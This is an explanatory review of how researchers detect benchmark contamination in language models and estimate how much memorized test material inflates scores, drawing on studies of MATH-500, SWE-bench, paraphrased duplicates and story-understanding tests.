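Distillation can copy an unlearned model's outputs without copying all of the skill that unlearning suppressed. Lee and colleagues used standard methods to make models unlearn Korean or multiplication, then trained a new model, the student, to imitate each unlearned model. The students relearned the lost skill far more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never had it. The effect was weaker when the initial unlearning was less complete. In arithmetic, one method left the unlearned model able to solve 6.8% of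 the forbidden problems, compared with 1.3% for another method, and its student relearned more easily.

The distillation experiments did not test memorized passages, for which a teacher could pass on more than its text output shows. If the teacher still ranks each correct word second, a student that copies all its probabilities will learn that ranking too. A version that needs less computation, 60 to 80% of that for full retraining, mixes random noise into the unlearned weights before distillation. In either version, the student shows that general ability can survive without the forgotten material, as any control model does, but it does not show where the original model kept that material.

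## What recall of a benchmark shows about a test score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. To check for it, they often give a model the start of a test question and see whether it produces the rest word for word. If it does, they usually conclude that the model trained on the test and that its score is therefore too high.

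Whether a model can recite a benchmark does not reliably show whether training on it raised the model's score. Liu and colleagues found that a model can complete text it never trained on by continuing a pattern or drawing on near-copies. A model that did train on a question may never have seen the answer, or may have been able to solve the question anyway. A model may also score higher because it trained on a test, even if it cannot recite any of it.

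A score is inflated if it is higher than the same model would have got without training on the test. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share r of the questions and could have solved a share q of those unaided. Recall then raises its score by

r × (1 − q)

If r is 50% and q is 80%, the model gains 10 percentage points. A completion test gives a rough estimate of r at best, and no information about q.

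### Completing mathematics questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each question in six mathematics benchmarks and counted how often greedy decoding produced the rest exactly. The table compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Llama 3.1 8B. AIME 2025 and the version of LiveMathBench they used came out after both models.

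| Benchmark | Qwen, given 80% | Qwen, given 60% | Qwen, given 40% | Llama, given 80% | Llama, given 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 55.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 4.8% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

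Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, which it can't have trained on, and Llama completed three. AIME questions often end with a stock request such as "Find m + n", so a model can guess the last few words from the format. Given only the first 60%, neither model completed any question from the two newer benchmarks, but Qwen still completed more than half of MATH-500. Guessing can't explain that difference. General skill at writing mathematics questions can't explain it either, because Qwen completed only one of the 272 questions in Minerva Math, which has been public since 2022.

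Qwen almost certainly trained on much of MATH-500, but it is harder to tell whether it also recalled the answers. Given the first 60% of each question, it reached the right answer for 53.6% of them, compared with 2.4% for Llama on the same benchmark and 2.0% for Qwen on LiveMathBench. But a model that recalls the rest of a question can then solve it without recalling the answer. In one example, Qwen received "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" It then gave a chain of reasoning and the correct answer, 7. A capable model can get 7 by counting the divisors of 24 greater than 1. Changing 24 to 36 would make the correct answer 8, so a model that still answered 7 would probably be repeating the published answer.

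Wu and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. They reproduced other researchers' finding that Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose even when the rewards were random. On new, randomly generated arithmetic problems, however, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. But the new problems were also a different kind of task, long sums with decimal answers rather than competition problems, and only the sums earned partial credit for near misses. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the prompt format.

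The size of the inflation is therefore unknown. If Qwen had memorized the answers to the 54.6% of questions it could complete, and could have solved three quarters of those questions without recall, then recall would have added about 14 points to its score. Measuring the actual inflation would require a control model trained without MATH-500.

### Software tasks

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers checked for OpenAI in 2024.

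*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave models only the bug report and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 69% of other SWE-bench tasks. It did so for 59% of newer reports from the same projects and 55% of reports from seven other popular projects.

o3 saw no code, so the 55% shows how much a model can do with general knowledge of well-known software. Its advantage on Verified tasks suggests that it had also learned something about those particular bugs. Part of that advantage may exist because the engineers had removed tasks with vague descriptions. But that selection can't explain why o3 also did ten points better on the unchecked SWE-bench tasks than on newer reports from the same projects.

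When Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before each published fix, Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one of the changes exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks. This figure is harder to interpret because one guessable line was enough for a task to count, and they did not run the same test on newer tasks.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes, but the published examples vary in what they prove:

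- GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the published fix, which returns early if the username or password is missing. Many programmers would write the same line.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code below it word for word. But the fix deleted those lines, so they belong to the old version of the program, which every model can read during the test.
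- Gemini 3 Flash received little more than a task's identifier and produced details of the fix, including the exact line numbers. It could not have worked these out.

A better sign of an inflated score came from a task whose hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes. The model needed to recall this fact rather than a passage of the benchmark, so a completion test could have missed the problem.

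Contamination was only one of OpenAI's reasons for dropping the benchmark. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. A developer's decision to drop a benchmark is therefore not in itself evidence that models had memorized it.

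### Disguising the test

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much familiarity with SWE-bench Verified affects a model's score. They first had people question models about the tasks, and found signs of leaked information for more than 65% of tasks in every model. For more than 18%, the model could recall details of the fix or the tests. To disguise the tasks, they then reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. The bugs and the programs' behaviour stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

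| Model | Original tasks | Only the report reworded | Only the names replaced | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, saw its score fall from 56.7% to 42.3% on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Changing the names had the largest effect. Rewording the report made almost no difference, so the models did not depend on its exact wording. In one task, an agent took 37 actions to fix a bug in the original code and 217 in the disguised version, but it submitted the same fix both times.

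Disguised code might simply be harder to work with. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. Subtracting the change on new tasks from the change on old ones gives an estimate of what familiarity was worth:

(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.3 − 17.3) = 11.2 percentage points

The estimate is rough because 17.3% of 110 is only 19 tasks. On the old tasks, the disguise reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. The same proportional drop on the new tasks would have been four or five successes, which random variation could obscure.

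Familiarity also includes legitimate experience, not just memory of the test. A programmer who has used Django for years would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it. The models still kept 75 to 92% of their original scores, so signs of leakage in two thirds of the tasks don't mean that two thirds of the score came from recall.

### Test questions in other words

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of words or characters that also occur in the test. This search can raise false alarms, for example when two different multiple-choice questions have the same answer options. It also misses test questions that have been reworded or translated. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), models trained on rephrased test questions matched GPT-4, then one of the best models, on tests of general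 knowledge, programming and school mathematics.

Later work found such material in real training data. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 contaminated benchmark items that only a search for similar wording flagged. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that fragments of solutions and online discussions can also remain after developers remove the original questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest search so far in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1% sample of the rest. A program picked out the texts closest in meaning to each test item, and another language model judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item. If so, they counted the example as a semantic duplicate. They found at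 least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition tasks. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure the effect on scores, they trained Olmo 3 on versions of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The ZebraLogic results in the table are for paraphrased puzzles.

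| Benchmark | Score before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Semantic duplicates: trained half | Semantic duplicates: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on questions it had not trained on in any form. It can't have recalled those answers, so it must have learned how to handle that kind of question. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates did not help. The results for ZebraLogic are less clear, because training on paraphrases barely helped and Olmo 3 had already trained on about half the test by mistake.

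Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic number of duplicates, four of each question in 10,000 training examples, a rate they estimated from MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, however, more than half of this gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

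A gain on a benchmark is called shallow if it doesn't carry over to related tests. The gain on MuSR didn't, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test from the start, so an improvement would have been hard to see. After training on MBPP duplicates, the model's score on a different programming test, HumanEval, rose from 55% to 67%. This looks like ordinary learning. One MBPP problem, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of Python code will contain. Training on that function inflates the score if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can solve unfamiliar problems, but not if they want to know whether it can write common functions.

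These gains are consistent with Shilov and colleagues' finding that paraphrases add little to verbatim recall, because a model that has learned the method or the fact can answer a question without remembering its wording. A completion test measures only recall of wording, so it can miss much of what a model has gained from training on a benchmark.

### Verbatim and gist memory of stories

Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, applied the distinction between verbatim and gist memory, which comes from fuzzy-trace theory, to tests of story understanding. Most of these tests use famous films, novels and television series, so a model may know the original script. In the main task, the model reads a scene without the speakers' names and has to say who is talking. Jiang and Ferraro tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, all from 2024, in two settings:

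- **Inductive.** The text stays the same, but the prompt tells the model to rely on relationships, events and personalities and not to recall who said the lines.
- **Restrictive.** The characters get names from another culture, so that Sheldon and Amy become Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang.

In the inductive setting, accuracy at naming the speaker fell by about ten points or less. Telling the models to answer from direct recall gave nearly the same accuracy as the ordinary prompt, and Jiang and Ferraro take this as a sign that the models were already relying on recall. In the restrictive setting, they report a drop of up to 45.2%, though their detailed results show a slightly larger drop for GPT-4o, from 78.2% to 32.0%. The drops were much smaller on other tasks. GPT-4o lost 5.7 points on questions about scenes from *Friends*, where the answer is in the text, and 4.0 points on judging personality.

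Jiang and Ferraro conclude that models depend heavily on verbatim memory. GPT-4o could name the source of 98% of the original excerpts, but only 40% of those with new names. However, a character's name also cues gist memory. A viewer who knows that Sheldon is arrogant and literal-minded can pick out his lines without remembering any of them, but can't connect that knowledge to a character called Jie Zhang. The drop therefore measures the loss of both kinds of memory. The names listed for *Friends* also swap the characters' genders, which could mislead a model.

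To check that the renamed questions were still fair, three people answered 100 of them with both sets of names. The two who did not know the series scored about the same on both versions, but the one who knew it scored 7.2 points lower on the renamed version. One person is too few to prove anything, but we would expect this result if renaming also takes away legitimate knowledge.

Asking a model to ignore what it knows has a similar weakness, because the instruction may suppress programming expertise along with any memorized answers. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports that accuracy on questions about software projects dropped substantially when researchers gave models this instruction. Some of the models' answers were nearly identical to accepted answers on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. However, one of these was the advice to replace the Java type "int" with "Integer", which a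 model could give without having seen the forum.

### What an evaluator can infer

An evaluator learns more by combining a completion test with the model's score on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, written after the model's training ended. Running the completion test on the new questions too shows how many endings the model can guess.

| | Score falls on fresh items | Score holds on fresh items |
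|---|---|---|
| Model recites the test | It probably trained on the test and gained from it. The size of the fall is a rough estimate of the gain. | It probably trained on the test but could have solved most of it anyway. The score is still a fair guide to ability. |
| Model does not recite the test | It may have trained on paraphrases, solutions or similar questions, or the fresh items may be harder. | There is no sign of inflation, unless the training data also covered questions like the fresh ones. |

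A lower score on fresh items is hard to interpret if those items are harder than the originals. To check, the evaluator can give both sets to a model trained before the original benchmark was published. If that model's score falls just as much, the difference in difficulty explains the drop. For the newest benchmarks, such a model may be too weak to give a useful comparison, and it would be better to test people who have seen neither set.
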